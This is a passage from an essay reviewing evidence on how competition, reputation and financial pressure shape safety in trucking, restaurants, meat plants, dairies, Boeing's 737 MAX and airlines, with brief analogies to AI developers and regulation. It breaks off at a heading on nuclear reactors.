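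Comparing old and new companies at one moment cannot show that any company improved. Suppose half of all entrants have 0.5 crashes per million miles and the other half have 1.0. If they all drive the same distance, the average is 0.75. If the half with more crashes go out of business within five years, the survivors will average 0.5 even though none of them improved. The oldest companies had also entered when the Interstate Commerce Commission was turning many applicants away, so they may have been better managed from the start.

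The Volpe Center's *Background to New Entrant Safety Fitness Assurance Process* (2000) reviews later federal research, which produced mixed results. A 1995 study found that crash rates fell from 0.505 per million miles in a company's first year to 0.411 after ten years. The researchers then discovered that they had counted only preventable crashes and that the official definition of a crash had changed partway through their data. When they corrected for these problems in 1998, the oldest companies usually had the lowest crash rate, but the rate did not decline steadily with age.

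Compliance with safety rules improved steadily as companies got older. Companies up to two years old had 9.8 violations of one important class of driver rules per 1,000 drivers, compared with 2.1 at companies more than ten years old. Some of the "new" companies had been operating for years before they registered, which would tend to hide improvement with experience.

In 2000 the Volpe Center, a federal transport research centre, compared new and experienced companies again, using a scoring system that combined several sources of data. The system rated the crash record of 48% of new companies as deficient, compared with 24% of experienced ones. However, it could only score companies with enough data, which recent entrants were less likely to have. The entrants it did score may have been unusual, for example because they had already been in crashes.

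The evidence that new companies break more rules is stronger than the evidence that they crash more often, and violations and crashes may not be closely related. At the 1987 conference, Corsi and Fanara reported that they found no statistically significant link between entrants' higher crash rates and the violations one would expect to cause crashes. Entrants might crash more for other reasons. Moses and Savage note, for example, that small new companies tended to pay below-average wages and so hired less able drivers.

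### Teaching new companies to be safe

Since 2003, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which oversees truck and bus companies, has run a programme for new ones. A company can start operating as soon as it registers, but must later pass a safety audit. When the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, examined the programme in 2012, the audit was due within 18 months. The audit covered drivers' qualifications and hours, vehicle maintenance, crash records, and drug and alcohol testing, and was mainly meant to teach companies the rules. A company that failed could keep operating while it submitted a plan to correct the problems.

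*The impact of new entrants and the new entrant program* (Cantor, Corsi and Grimm, 2017) found that companies that had entered before the programme began had significantly better safety records than new ones. The programme's audits may still have helped, because the older companies also had more experience, and the gap might have been wider without the programme.

A separate federal project suggests that part of the problem is inexperience. From 2010 to 2012, small new companies took a course of safety training and tests. The FMCSA reported that they afterwards failed fewer audits, had fewer roadside violations and crashes, kept their drivers longer, and were more likely to stay in business. These results are persuasive only if the companies that completed the course were not already more careful than the rest.

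More recent figures are less encouraging. FreightWaves' *FMCSA data shows rise in crash rates among new-entrant carriers* describes preliminary data in which companies that entered in 2018 appeared to become less safe over time, rather than improving with experience. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reports that about twice as many trucking companies enter each year as regulators can audit.

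### Companies that return under a new name

A company with a bad record can close and register again as a new one. Regulators call these companies chameleon carriers. In August 2008 a bus crash in Sherman, Texas, killed 17 passengers. Investigators found that the operator was a chameleon carrier that the FMCSA had ordered off the road two months earlier.

Proving that a company is a chameleon takes a long investigation, so nobody knows how many there are. GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012) instead searched for companies that looked like chameleons, in two steps:

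1. It compared about 326,000 companies that registered from 2005 to 2010 with all companies that had registered since 1974, looking for matching names, addresses, phone numbers and other details.
2. It kept the matches in which the older company had a reason to disappear, such as a severe crash, a fine or an order to stop operating.

This left 5,640 companies, or 1.7% of the total. Some were probably innocent, since companies can change hands after a divorce or a death, for example. But older companies with a reason to hide were about twice as likely as other companies to match a new one, a difference that innocent changes and coincidences alone should not produce.

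By the end of 2010, 18% of the suspected chameleons had been in a crash that killed or injured someone, compared with 6% of other new companies. The chameleons' crashes killed 217 people. The comparison probably exaggerates how dangerous they were per mile, because GAO included companies that registered but never operated, and a chameleon is more likely to operate since it already has trucks and customers.

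GAO's figures also help to separate deliberate evasion from inexperience. Suspected chameleons made up only 5% of the new companies that had severe crashes. The other 95% had no detectable history to hide, though some may have disguised themselves better and others may have been careless without having a previous record. Still, chameleons seem to be a small and unusually dangerous group that accounts for little of the total harm from new companies.

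Chameleon carriers, trucking companies that registered again as new companies to evade regulations, were hard to deter because registering was easy and the fines could be small. Before 2008, a company could register again with the same name, address and phone number without anyone checking for a match. The fine for a first violation was $200 to $500, although the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration could impose higher penalties on proven chameleons and make them pay the old company's fines.

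After the Sherman crash, the FMCSA began investigating every new bus company, and in 2009 it added household movers. By May 2011 it had rejected 1,408 of 5,777 applications. Another 527 movers switched their applications to freight, which the FMCSA did not vet, and officials suspected some did so to avoid scrutiny. GAO later confirmed that the FMCSA extended the checks to freight companies in February 2016.

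Franchise value and reputation restrain a company only if its owners lose something when it closes. When a chameleon carrier closes, its owners keep most of the business and lose only the name, so the threat of closure has little effect on them.

### Companies short of money

The evidence on financially weak companies is limited. Moses and Savage describe research by Garland Chow which found that trucking companies close to bankruptcy spent relatively less on safety, but did not establish that they crashed more often. Another study from 1987, by Edward Bruning, found that a 10% improvement in a company's return on investment went with a 3% lower accident rate. For example, a rise in return from 10% to 11% would go with 3 fewer crashes for every 100.

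Moses and Savage warn that Bruning's study had statistical weaknesses. Crashes also cost money, so a company could be unprofitable because it has many crashes. Drivers told other researchers that economic pressure had led them to adopt less safe practices since 1980, but a survey in 1970, when the government still controlled prices and entry, had found similar effects. Corsi (2012) still listed the safety of unprofitable companies among the industry's issues.

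Railways, by contrast, became more profitable after deregulation. Savage explains that price controls and unprofitable branch lines had left many US railways too poor to maintain their track. Accidents caused by track defects rose by two-thirds between 1975 and 1978. After Congress relaxed economic regulation in 1976 and 1980, the railways recovered and spent much more on track. By the early 2000s the rate of these accidents was a quarter of its 1978 peak.

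That fits the idea that financial weakness is dangerous, but the government also began inspecting much more track after 1978. The railways credited their better finances for the extra spending, while regulators argued that companies could now afford what inspectors had been asking for. Investment and inspections rose together for so long that it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

### Why the roads became safer anyway

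Moses and Savage report that the rate of fatal truck accidents fell from 0.064 per million truck miles in 1978 to 0.054 in 1983–85. If entrants and struggling companies were more dangerous, one might expect truck crashes to have increased after 1980. Fatal accidents are the best measure here because trucking companies reported the less serious ones themselves and had good reason to leave some out.

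Entrants can be more dangerous than other companies without having much effect on the industry's crash rate. If they drive 10% of all truck miles and crash 50% more often than everyone else, they raise that rate by only 5%. Better roads, safer vehicles, wider use of seat belts and less drunk driving could easily outweigh that. However, Savage notes that from the mid-1970s to about 2000 the rate of fatal crashes fell faster for large trucks than for vehicles in general, so safer roads don't fully explain the decline.

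Deregulation itself may have improved safety in one respect, by ending rules that had forced trucks to take roundabout routes. Companies then moved more of their traffic to interstate highways, which have much lower accident rates. Traynor and McCarthy (1991), in *Trucking Deregulation and Highway Safety*, argued that earlier research had concentrated on safety spending and ignored changes in routes and mileage. When they included all three, they found that deregulation had not made the roads more dangerous and might have made them safer.

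The government also watched trucking companies much more closely. Laws passed in 1982, 1984 and 1986 tightened vehicle standards, funded more inspections and created a national licence for truck drivers. Drivers banned in one state could no longer keep driving on a licence from another. Savage concludes that stronger oversight can prevent a decline in safety even when deregulation creates dangers. The national figures are consistent with this, but they cannot show what would have happened without the new laws.

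Greater competition can also cause deaths without making any company less careful. Savage cites Kenneth Boyer's estimate that deregulation caused between 30 and 230 extra deaths a year by moving some freight from railways to trucks, which are more dangerous. The crash rate per truck mile does not capture this effect, because trucks drive more miles but each mile may be as safe as before.

### What drivers did when a device recorded their hours

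Federal rules limit how long truck drivers may work, because tired drivers cause crashes. For decades drivers recorded their hours in paper logbooks, which are easy to falsify. On December 18, 2017, the government began requiring nearly all trucks to carry electronic logging devices, which are much harder to manipulate. It began enforcing the rule strictly in April 2018. The government had estimated that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

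Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring*, tested whether they did. According to a University of Arkansas summary, the data covered four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. Many of the largest trucking companies had installed the devices years earlier, so the new rule barely affected them. Scott and colleagues used eight of these companies as the control group in a difference-in-differences comparison with smaller companies.

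The rule achieved its immediate purpose. According to *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, the three researchers' MHL News article on an earlier version of the work, inspectors found an intentional violation of the limits on working hours in 10.6% of inspections of independent drivers with one truck before the rule. The share fell to 8.0% when the rule took effect and to 6.0% under strict enforcement. Large companies had few violations to begin with, and their rate hardly changed.

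Crashes did not fall among the companies that the rule affected most, and dangerous driving increased. These are the simple changes in weekly counts between roughly the same months of 2017 and 2018:

| Size of company | Unsafe driving violations | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| One truck | Up 43% | Up 11.6% |
| Two to six trucks | Up 19% | Up by a similar amount |
| Large companies | Up 6.5% | Slightly down, but not significantly |

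In the published study, unsafe driving violations at one-truck companies rose by 26%. This is the better estimate because it uses the comparison with large companies. The evidence on crashes is weaker. After adjusting for the amount of freight and the number of registered companies, Scott and colleagues were confident only that small companies' crashes had not fallen relative to those of large companies, though they may have risen.

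The likely explanation is that most of these drivers earn more when they deliver more. A driver who used to work an extra hour and hide it could no longer do so, but could make up some of the lost income by speeding, following other vehicles too closely or changing lanes more often, none of which the devices monitored. This shift may have reduced public safety overall, because earlier research had linked fatal truck crashes much more strongly to unsafe driving than to fatigue. Similarly, if regulators required AI developers to pass particular tests, a developer short of time might neglect safety work that nobody checks.

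The study covers only about the first eight months of the rule, and drivers may have adapted later. Large companies are also an imperfect comparison, because a one-truck business and a company with thousands of trucks may respond differently to a busy year.

The results also don't show that large companies care more about safety. These companies had already adjusted to the devices, so they lost nothing under the rule. They also find it easier to work within the limits because they can afford to leave spare trailers at customers' warehouses for loading, while an independent driver has to wait and loses working time. Their early adoption fits the argument that a company with more to lose takes more care, but they may have had other reasons to install the devices.

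Even under strict enforcement, small companies broke the limits more often than large ones. Scott and colleagues suggest that this is because inspectors check drivers so rarely that some still find breaking them worth the risk.

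## Meat plants, dairies and restaurants

Truck crashes mostly harm strangers, but contaminated food harms the people who buy it, so reputation should restrain a food company more than a trucking company. But diners can't see into the kitchen, and people who fall ill often don't know which meal was to blame. Food businesses that sell under a famous name also have far more reputation to lose than others. Researchers have compared famous and obscure businesses before and after regulators made their safety visible to customers.

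### Grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. In response, county inspectors began issuing a card after every visit from January 16, 1998: A for a score of 90 or more out of 100, B for the 80s, C for the 70s, and the numerical score for anything lower. They deducted 5 points for food at the wrong temperature, for example, and 3 for evidence of cockroaches. Some cities in the county at first let restaurants decide whether to display the card. By the end of 1998, 80% of restaurants were in cities that required them to display it.

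The county had inspected restaurants for years, but customers almost never saw the results. Inspectors could not impose fines, and they closed a restaurant only for a severe problem or for scoring below 60 twice in a row.

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared restaurants' inspection scores with sales tax records. Before the grade cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene did. Once display was compulsory, A restaurants earned 5.7% more than before the cards, B restaurants 0.7% more, and C restaurants 1% less. An A was therefore worth nearly $15,000 a year to a restaurant with average sales. Inspection scores rose by 4.4 points, after allowing for changes in the scoring rules.

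About a quarter of restaurants already met the A standard when hardly any customers could check their hygiene. *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene*, a 2009 study by Jin and Leslie, examines why. One possible reason is that a customer who has a bad experience at one branch of a chain may avoid the others, so a chain has more to lose from a dirty kitchen than an independent restaurant does.

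The scores fit this explanation. Before the cards were introduced, chain restaurants scored 3.7 points higher than otherwise similar independents in the same area. Chains with a larger share of their US branches in Los Angeles scored higher still, perhaps because their managers could watch each branch more closely.

Franchised branches have a weaker incentive to keep clean. Their owners pay to use the chain's name and keep whatever they save on cleaning, while the chain's other branches share any damage to its reputation. Before the cards, franchised branches scored 0.6 points lower than branches the chain owned. At Burger King the gap was 4.9 points, and it shrank to 0.1 after the cards were introduced.

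The gap in average hygiene scores between chains and independents roughly halved after January 1998. If chains scored higher because hygiene cost them less, for example because they have standard procedures, that advantage should have lasted, so cost is an unlikely explanation for the gap. Cost is even less likely to explain the difference between company-owned and franchised branches of one chain, because their costs are much the same.

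The evidence that franchisees cut corners is weaker than it appears from the Burger King figures. The average difference was small and statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. When 20 company-owned restaurants passed to franchisees before the cards were introduced, their average score rose from 78.9 to 83.2, although it should have fallen if franchisees cut corners. Jin and Leslie suggest that new owners of either kind tend to make improvements at first.

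A famous name seems to have mattered most when customers had no better evidence of a restaurant's hygiene. The cards let clean independent restaurants prove their hygiene, which previously only restaurants with a known brand could do.

In Maricopa County, Arizona, restaurants could choose whether to receive a letter grade. *Incomplete Disclosure* found that the better A restaurants tended to decline, while weaker A restaurants and stronger B restaurants accepted to stand out. The best restaurants probably expected customers to trust them without a grade. A market leader's failure to publish safety information is therefore hard to interpret, since the company could be confident that customers trust it or could have something to hide.

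### The disputed fall in food poisoning

Jin and Leslie also reported that the cards reduced hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%. Nearly 30 jurisdictions have since adopted restaurant grading. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) examined the debates they could trace and found that officials or commentators had cited the 20% figure in most of them.

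Ho and colleagues collected many more years of data and found another explanation. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had struck the south of the state. It peaked in about 1994, and its main source appeared to be a single egg ranch. Cases were already falling across the region when Los Angeles introduced its cards. In 1998 reported salmonella cases fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

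The original study had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including the north, which had escaped the outbreak. When Ho and colleagues applied the same method to the other southern counties, they found an equally large apparent benefit from grading, although none of those counties had changed its policy. They then compared Los Angeles directly with those counties and found that admissions had fallen by about 17% in both places, so none of the decline in Los Angeles could be attributed to the cards.

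In their 2019 reply, Jin and Leslie maintained that admissions fell relative to northern and central California, but accepted that there was no significant difference from the rest of the south. They suggested that the Los Angeles policy might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) consider this implausible in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*. The southern counties cover more than 55,000 square miles, and the decline began four years before the cards. The supposed effect also appeared everywhere in the first three months of 1998, before inspectors could have visited most restaurants in Los Angeles.

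The outbreak is the more convincing explanation, but grading may still have affected illness. Los Angeles had only about 213 hospital admissions for salmonella a year, so one outbreak could change the total sharply. Ho and colleagues acknowledged in an earlier version of their critique that the better methods could miss even a substantial benefit.

The critics did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so those still stand. But the scores are now less persuasive, because Jin and Leslie had used the fall in illness to show that kitchens really were cleaner and that inspectors had not just become more generous. The Transparency Policy Project reports some evidence that inspectors did become more lenient over time, and that grading led to inflated grades in San Diego. If inspectors raised scores of 87 or 88 to 90, the gap between chains' and independents' scores would also have narrowed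 without kitchens getting any cleaner.

Leniency cannot explain why chains scored higher before the cards existed, or why customers began to spend more at restaurants graded A. *Digitizing Disclosure* later found a similar effect on customers in San Francisco, where posting hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%, compared with higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning reduced them by a further 9% and made a restaurant less likely to receive a second warning.

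### Naming the chicken plants

A chicken slaughterhouse usually has no public reputation to protect, because it sells to other companies. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), which inspects US meat and poultry, tests carcasses for salmonella in sets of 51. In the early 2000s, a plant passed if no more than 12 carcasses tested positive. Plants that failed three times in a row faced closer oversight, but a court ruled in 2001 that the FSIS could not shut a plant for failing these tests.

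Ollinger and Bovay (2020), in *Producer Response to Public Disclosure of Food-Safety Information*, argue that this standard gave plants little reason to do better than a bare pass. About 40% of plants had no more than half the permitted number of positive samples, so better results were possible, but another 40% failed. In 2005, 14% of chicken samples tested positive. The FSIS had by then begun to put pressure on the industry, and Ollinger and Bovay followed 185 plants from 2000 to 2010 to see which ones responded:

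| Date | Action by the FSIS | Plants that improved |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–04 | Proposed to publish each plant's results, withdrew the proposal, then promised closer oversight of poor performers | The worst |
| 2006 | Sorted plants into three categories and threatened to publish names | All types |
| 2008 | Began naming plants outside the top category | The better performers |

By 2010 only 5% of samples were positive. The threat of publication may have achieved more than publication itself, perhaps because plants had two years to improve before their names were published. The new categories also gave plants that already passed a reason to improve further, since the top category allowed no more than 6 positive samples out of 51.

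This evidence lacks a comparison group, since the FSIS inspects all but the smallest plants. The 2006 announcement also promised good plants less oversight and bad ones more, and the FSIS gained access to a genetic technique that made it easier to trace an illness to a particular plant. Between 2000 and 2005, the share of positive samples had already fallen by half or more in beef and pork without the FSIS naming any plants. Publicity probably helped, but its share of the improvement is unknown.

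Customers were already putting pressure on many plants. Around 2000, two-thirds of chicken plants had contracts with buyers that set stricter safety standards than the FSIS did. Ollinger and Bovay cite earlier research linking these contracts to better salmonella results, though part of that link may come from buyers choosing plants that were already careful. Still, Ollinger and Rhodes (2017) conclude in *Regulation, Market Signals, and the Provision of Food Safety in Meat and Poultry* that contracts and other market pressures raise safety above the legal minimum.

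Contracts give a little-known supplier some of the same incentives as a well-known one. A large buyer with a reputation to protect can set standards that diners could not check themselves, and reward plants that meet them with a higher price or guaranteed sales. Hospitals did not offer makers of generic injections these rewards. Publishing each plant's results can give the same information to buyers without such contracts.

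### How a safety rule can favour large firms

In 1996 the FSIS introduced a much broader rule, which required each meat and poultry plant to identify in advance the steps at which contamination could occur, control them, and follow a written plan. This approach is called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, or HACCP. The rule also introduced the salmonella tests. According to an estimate that Ollinger and Bovay cite, the rule reduced salmonella illnesses from chicken by 190,000 a year between 1996 and 2000, although test results for chicken worsened after that.

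A plant has to write a plan and train staff to follow it, however much meat it processes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this costs every plant $100,000 a year. A plant that produces 100 million pounds of meat a year pays a tenth of a cent per pound, which is trivial, while one that produces 500,000 pounds pays 20 cents per pound, which could ruin it.

The real difference was probably smaller, because a small plant needs a simpler plan. Survey data in *The Impact of HACCP on Costs and Product Exit* (Hooker, Nayga and Siebert, 2002) still showed higher compliance costs at very small meat processors, even after allowing for scale. Other estimates put sanitation and process control at about the same share of costs in large and small plants.

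Plant closures offer another test. Small plants might close more often than large ones for reasons unrelated to regulation, so it is more useful to compare small plants at different times. Muth, Wohlgenant and Karns (2007), in *Did the Pathogen Reduction … Regulation Cause Slaughter Plants to Exit?*, compared the years before, during and after the rule's introduction. Small meat slaughter plants were more likely to close while the rule was coming in than before it, but less likely afterwards, possibly because some plants that would soon have closed anyway closed earlier. For small poultry plants, Muth and colleagues found little effect during the introduction but a possible one later.

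These closures can benefit the large plants that remain. In the example above, suppose that the loss of small competitors raises the price of meat by 1 cent a pound. The large plant then earns $1 million more a year and spends $100,000 to comply, so it gains $900,000. It would have reason to support the rule even if it had no interest in safety. Critics make a similar charge against leading AI developers that call for regulation.

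Large firms can profit from a good rule. A hazard-control rule, for example, can prevent thousands of illnesses while also driving out small competitors. Because of that profit, a market leader's support for regulation is weak evidence of how much it cares about safety. Support for a rule that costs the leader more than it costs its rivals would be better evidence.

The form of a rule also affects who benefits. Publishing test results helps a small, careful firm prove itself at little cost, as restaurant grades did. Requiring elaborate procedures favours firms that can spread the cost over large sales. The two approaches could therefore raise safety by similar amounts but have opposite effects on the leader's advantage.

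### When one company's fraud hurts its rivals

In 2008 Chinese investigators found that someone had added melamine, an industrial chemical, to milk and infant formula. Melamine makes watered-down milk appear to contain more protein, but it can cause kidney stones. By December, four infants had died and about 51,900 children had been hospitalized.

Sanlu was the company at the centre of the scandal. Officials blamed farmers and milk collecting stations, but a local farmer quoted by East Asia Forum said Sanlu controlled the only milking station in the village and had put farmers under heavy pressure. The Nation's *Milk Scandal Taints China's Self-Image* described an industry in which heavily advertised brands depended on many small, scattered producers. A prominent brand gives a company a reason to prevent contamination, but that doesn't help much if the company puts heavy pressure on its suppliers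 or cannot monitor them.

The scandal also hurt companies that had sold clean milk. *Collective Reputation in Trade* (Bai, Gazze and Wang, 2019) tracked Chinese dairy exports using company records and official inspection reports. Export revenue at firms with contaminated products fell by 84% relative to the national trend for industry, and the effect on firms without contaminated products was 64% as large. Foreign buyers apparently judged firms by their country as well as by their own records.

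Firms that government inspectors had cleared did no better than firms they had never examined. In Los Angeles, by contrast, customers responded to the official grades. A certificate protects a careful company only if buyers trust the issuer, and the scandal had given buyers reason to doubt Chinese oversight as well as Chinese milk.

The damage spread less in countries where people had better information about the companies involved, and new firms suffered more than established ones. Buyers can use an established firm's record to distinguish it from the offender, but an entrant has little except the group's reputation. The published version by Bai and colleagues (2022) also examines the role of earlier export experience.

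Shared reputation changes a leader's interest in its rivals' safety. Normally a rival's accident is good for the leader, because customers switch. But if customers blame the whole industry, the leader loses too. Suppose that an industry sells $100 billion a year and the leader has half the market. A small rival then causes a scandal, and the leader's share rises to 55%:

| Fall in the industry's sales | Leader's sales before | Leader's sales after |
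|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50 billion | $52.25 billion |
| 30% | $50 billion | $38.5 billion |

In the first case, the leader gains from its rival's failure and has no commercial reason to prevent it. In the second, it loses $11.5 billion, so it should be willing to pay for safety at other companies, for example by sharing its methods or pressing for common standards. This gives a leader a second reason to support regulation, compatible with the first because the same rule may both make rivals safer and raise their costs.

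If the small rival has sales of $2 billion, it can lose at most that amount, even though its scandal would cost the industry $30 billion. Other companies bear most of the damage, as they do when a franchisee is careless. Shared reputation can therefore increase the leader's interest in everyone's safety while leaving the smallest firms with little reason to protect that reputation. It can also weaken the leader's own reason to be careful, if customers will punish it for other companies' failures whatever it does.

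*The Economics of Collective Brands* argues, more hopefully, that sharing a brand can encourage producers to invest in quality. This might work in a restaurant chain because the head office chooses who may use the name and inspects the branches. China's dairies shared a national reputation but had no such control over one another. A leading firm in their position can insist on safety from its own suppliers, but it needs an agreement with its rivals, or a regulator that buyers trust, to protect itself from other producers' safety failures.

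## Aircraft makers, airlines and nuclear plants

An airliner crash or a reactor meltdown can cost a company billions of dollars, so these industries are a good test of whether a firm with a lot to lose takes more care. Crashes and meltdowns are also much harder to hide than dirty kitchens. But they are rare, so researchers have to study single disasters closely or count less serious events.

### Why Boeing updated an old aircraft

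In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. Boeing's competing aircraft, the 737, dated from the 1960s, and Boeing was planning to replace it with an entirely new aircraft around the end of the decade. In January 2011 the head of Boeing's airliner business told employees that he saw no compelling business case for giving the 737 new engines.

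He changed his mind within months. The fullest account is the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. Citing the New York Times, the report describes a phone call in spring 2011 in which the head of American Airlines warned Boeing's chief executive that American was about to order hundreds of Airbus aircraft. American had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade. In July it ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus, half of them A320neos, and promised to buy 100 re-engined 737s. Boeing announced the 737 MAX in August, nine months after Airbus had launched the A320neo.

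An industry analyst estimated that designing a new aircraft would cost Boeing about $10 billion and fitting new engines to the 737 about $3 billion. Fitting new engines would also take less time, which would give Airbus less opportunity to win over Boeing's customers. Boeing's choice to do this was closer to preemption than to gambling when behind. Its executives regarded an all-new aircraft as the gamble and the familiar 737 as the safe choice. They seemed to be right commercially, since Boeing had more than 3,600 orders for the MAX by March 2017. But a choice that reduces a company's commercial risk can still increase the danger to its customers.

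### From a sales promise to two crashes

The MAX's engines were larger than the old ones and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle at which it met the air, but MCAS relied on only one.

Boeing wanted pilots who already flew the 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without training in a simulator. Under its contract with Southwest Airlines, the first US buyer, Boeing had to discount each aircraft by at least $1 million if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so that requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

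The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that this goal affected several decisions about safety:

- In 2013 managers rejected a computed airspeed reading that pilots could have compared with the measured one. It would have added costs and might have led the FAA to require simulator training.
- Later that year employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might mean more certification work and training.
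- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and had called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, airlines or their pilots about the test, although no rule required it to.

In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS to act more strongly at low speeds. Within hours of approving the change, it asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

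On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to bring it back up, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way on March 10, 2019, killing 157. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

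### How much competition explains

The committee's staff grouped their findings under five themes:

| Theme | Example |
|---|---|
| Production pressure | In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from tests of whether changes to the aircraft's electronics had broken anything |
| Faulty assumptions | Boeing expected pilots to correct MCAS failures, though most did not know MCAS existed |
| Concealment | Boeing delivered about 200 aircraft with a sensor warning that it knew did not work on most of them |
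| Conflicts of interest | Boeing employees whose job was to represent the FAA did not pass on safety concerns |
| Influence over the regulator | FAA managers overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour |

They directly attributed only the production pressure to competition with Airbus. Competition may also have contributed to the concealment, since Boeing wanted to avoid costly training. But relying on a single sensor was an engineering mistake, and a stronger regulator could have caught it. A draft FAA review after the first crash concluded that Boeing had complied with the regulations, so the rules were inadequate.

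Boeing had similar problems with the 787, an all-new aircraft that was not a response to the A320neo. Authorities around the world grounded it in January 2013 after two battery incidents. US investigators blamed flawed safety assumptions and inadequate FAA oversight, much as the committee later did with the MAX. Boeing could easily have afforded more testing, since it spent $43.1 billion buying back shares between 2013 and 2019. Some current and former employees told the committee that financial goals had gradually displaced engineering ones after Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997.

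The MAX is also only one case, which investigators examined because it ended in disaster. Other manufacturers may have rushed to catch up with a rival without causing a crash, and no congressional committee would have investigated them. The case shows that competitive pressure can affect an aircraft's design, but not how often manufacturers that are behind compromise safety.

The MAX case also shows a weakness in the argument that franchise value makes firms careful. By January 2020 the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion, far more than the $7 billion difference between the two estimated development costs. But managers can protect a business only from dangers they know about. The MAX's chief project engineer told the committee that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had struggled with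 it.

### Airline profits and later accidents

Airlines rarely compete openly on safety, although Savage calls it arguably the most important quality of commercial aviation. Passengers can't see how well an airline maintains its aircraft, so an airline short of money may be able to spend less on maintenance without losing customers straight away.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether less profitable airlines had more accidents, using data on 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. An accident meant a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to an aircraft. The average airline had 1.3 accidents a year but only one fatal accident every six years, so Rose concentrated on the total. The statistical model was

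expected accidents = departures × exp(*b* × last year's operating margin + other factors).

Operating margin is the share of revenue left after operating costs, before interest and tax. Rose used the previous year's margin because an accident can reduce profits in the year it happens. The other factors included flight length, experience and the year.

The estimate of *b* was −0.969. An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the data, would therefore have about 7% fewer accidents the following year. Starting from the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

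This estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The estimated link became stronger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own average over the period, so lasting differences in management cannot explain it.

The link also depended on size. Rose also studied incidents, which are hazardous events that stop short of an accident, from 1981 to 1986. These are the changes that went with a margin one percentage point higher, worked out from the estimates that compare each airline with itself:

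| Size of airline | Accidents | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.7% fewer | 4.1% fewer |
| Medium | 1.8% fewer | 2.7% fewer |
| Large | 0.7% fewer (not significant) | 0.7% more |

The accident data are too sparse to establish that the three groups differ. The incident data show a clear difference, but airlines have some discretion over what they report. A prosperous large airline might report more incidents because it is better at noticing them. Rose points out that if struggling small airlines report fewer incidents, the true link for them is stronger than it appears.

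Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the FAA may watch them more closely and leave them less room to cut safety spending. Even the "small" airlines were fairly large, since the study excluded commuter airlines and most regional ones. The results are about profits rather than rank, but they suggest that regulators should pay particular attention to smaller airlines in bad years, as with the trucking companies short of money.

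### Airlines close to their profit targets

Peter Madsen, a management professor at Brigham Young University, found a different pattern among 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its target, and less likely when profits were far above or below it. According to BYU, each 10% deviation from the target was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident.

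Madsen drew on the behavioural theory of the firm, according to The Daily Universe's *BYU Study Finds Link Between Airline Profitability and Risk* (2012). In this theory, managers judge success against a target rather than simply maximising profit. An airline slightly below its target might reach it by postponing maintenance or training. An airline far below its target cannot close the gap that way, and one far above has no need to. Madsen doubts that managers deliberately trade safety for profit. Dawn's *Less safety conscious firms* (2015) describes the suggested cause as a subconscious tendency to pay less attention to safety.

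The two studies agree that an airline is safer when it is doing unusually well, but they disagree about one that is doing unusually badly. Part of the reason may be that Rose's model allows accidents only to rise or fall steadily with profit, so it could not detect a peak in the middle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an airline aims for a margin of 5% and that its accident rate depends on its actual margin as follows:

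| Margin | Accidents per million departures |
|---|---|
| −5% | 2 |
| 5% | 4 |
| 15% | 2 |

If the data covered all three margins equally, Rose's method would show no link between profit and accidents. If most of the data came from years when the airline met or beat its target, the method would show that profit improves safety.

Most of Rose's data also came from before 1978, when the government still controlled fares and routes, while all of Madsen's came from after deregulation. Madsen studied many more airlines, and the results may depend on which ones each study included. Neither study assigned profits at random, so something else, such as closer inspections of failing airlines, could explain why the worst performers in Madsen's data had fewer accidents.

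Madsen's pattern resembles the one among weightlifters, who took more risk when a medal was just out of reach than when they were far behind. If both findings are right, the most dangerous position is just short of a goal, whether the goal is to beat a rival or to meet a budget.

### Reactors that earn nothing when idle

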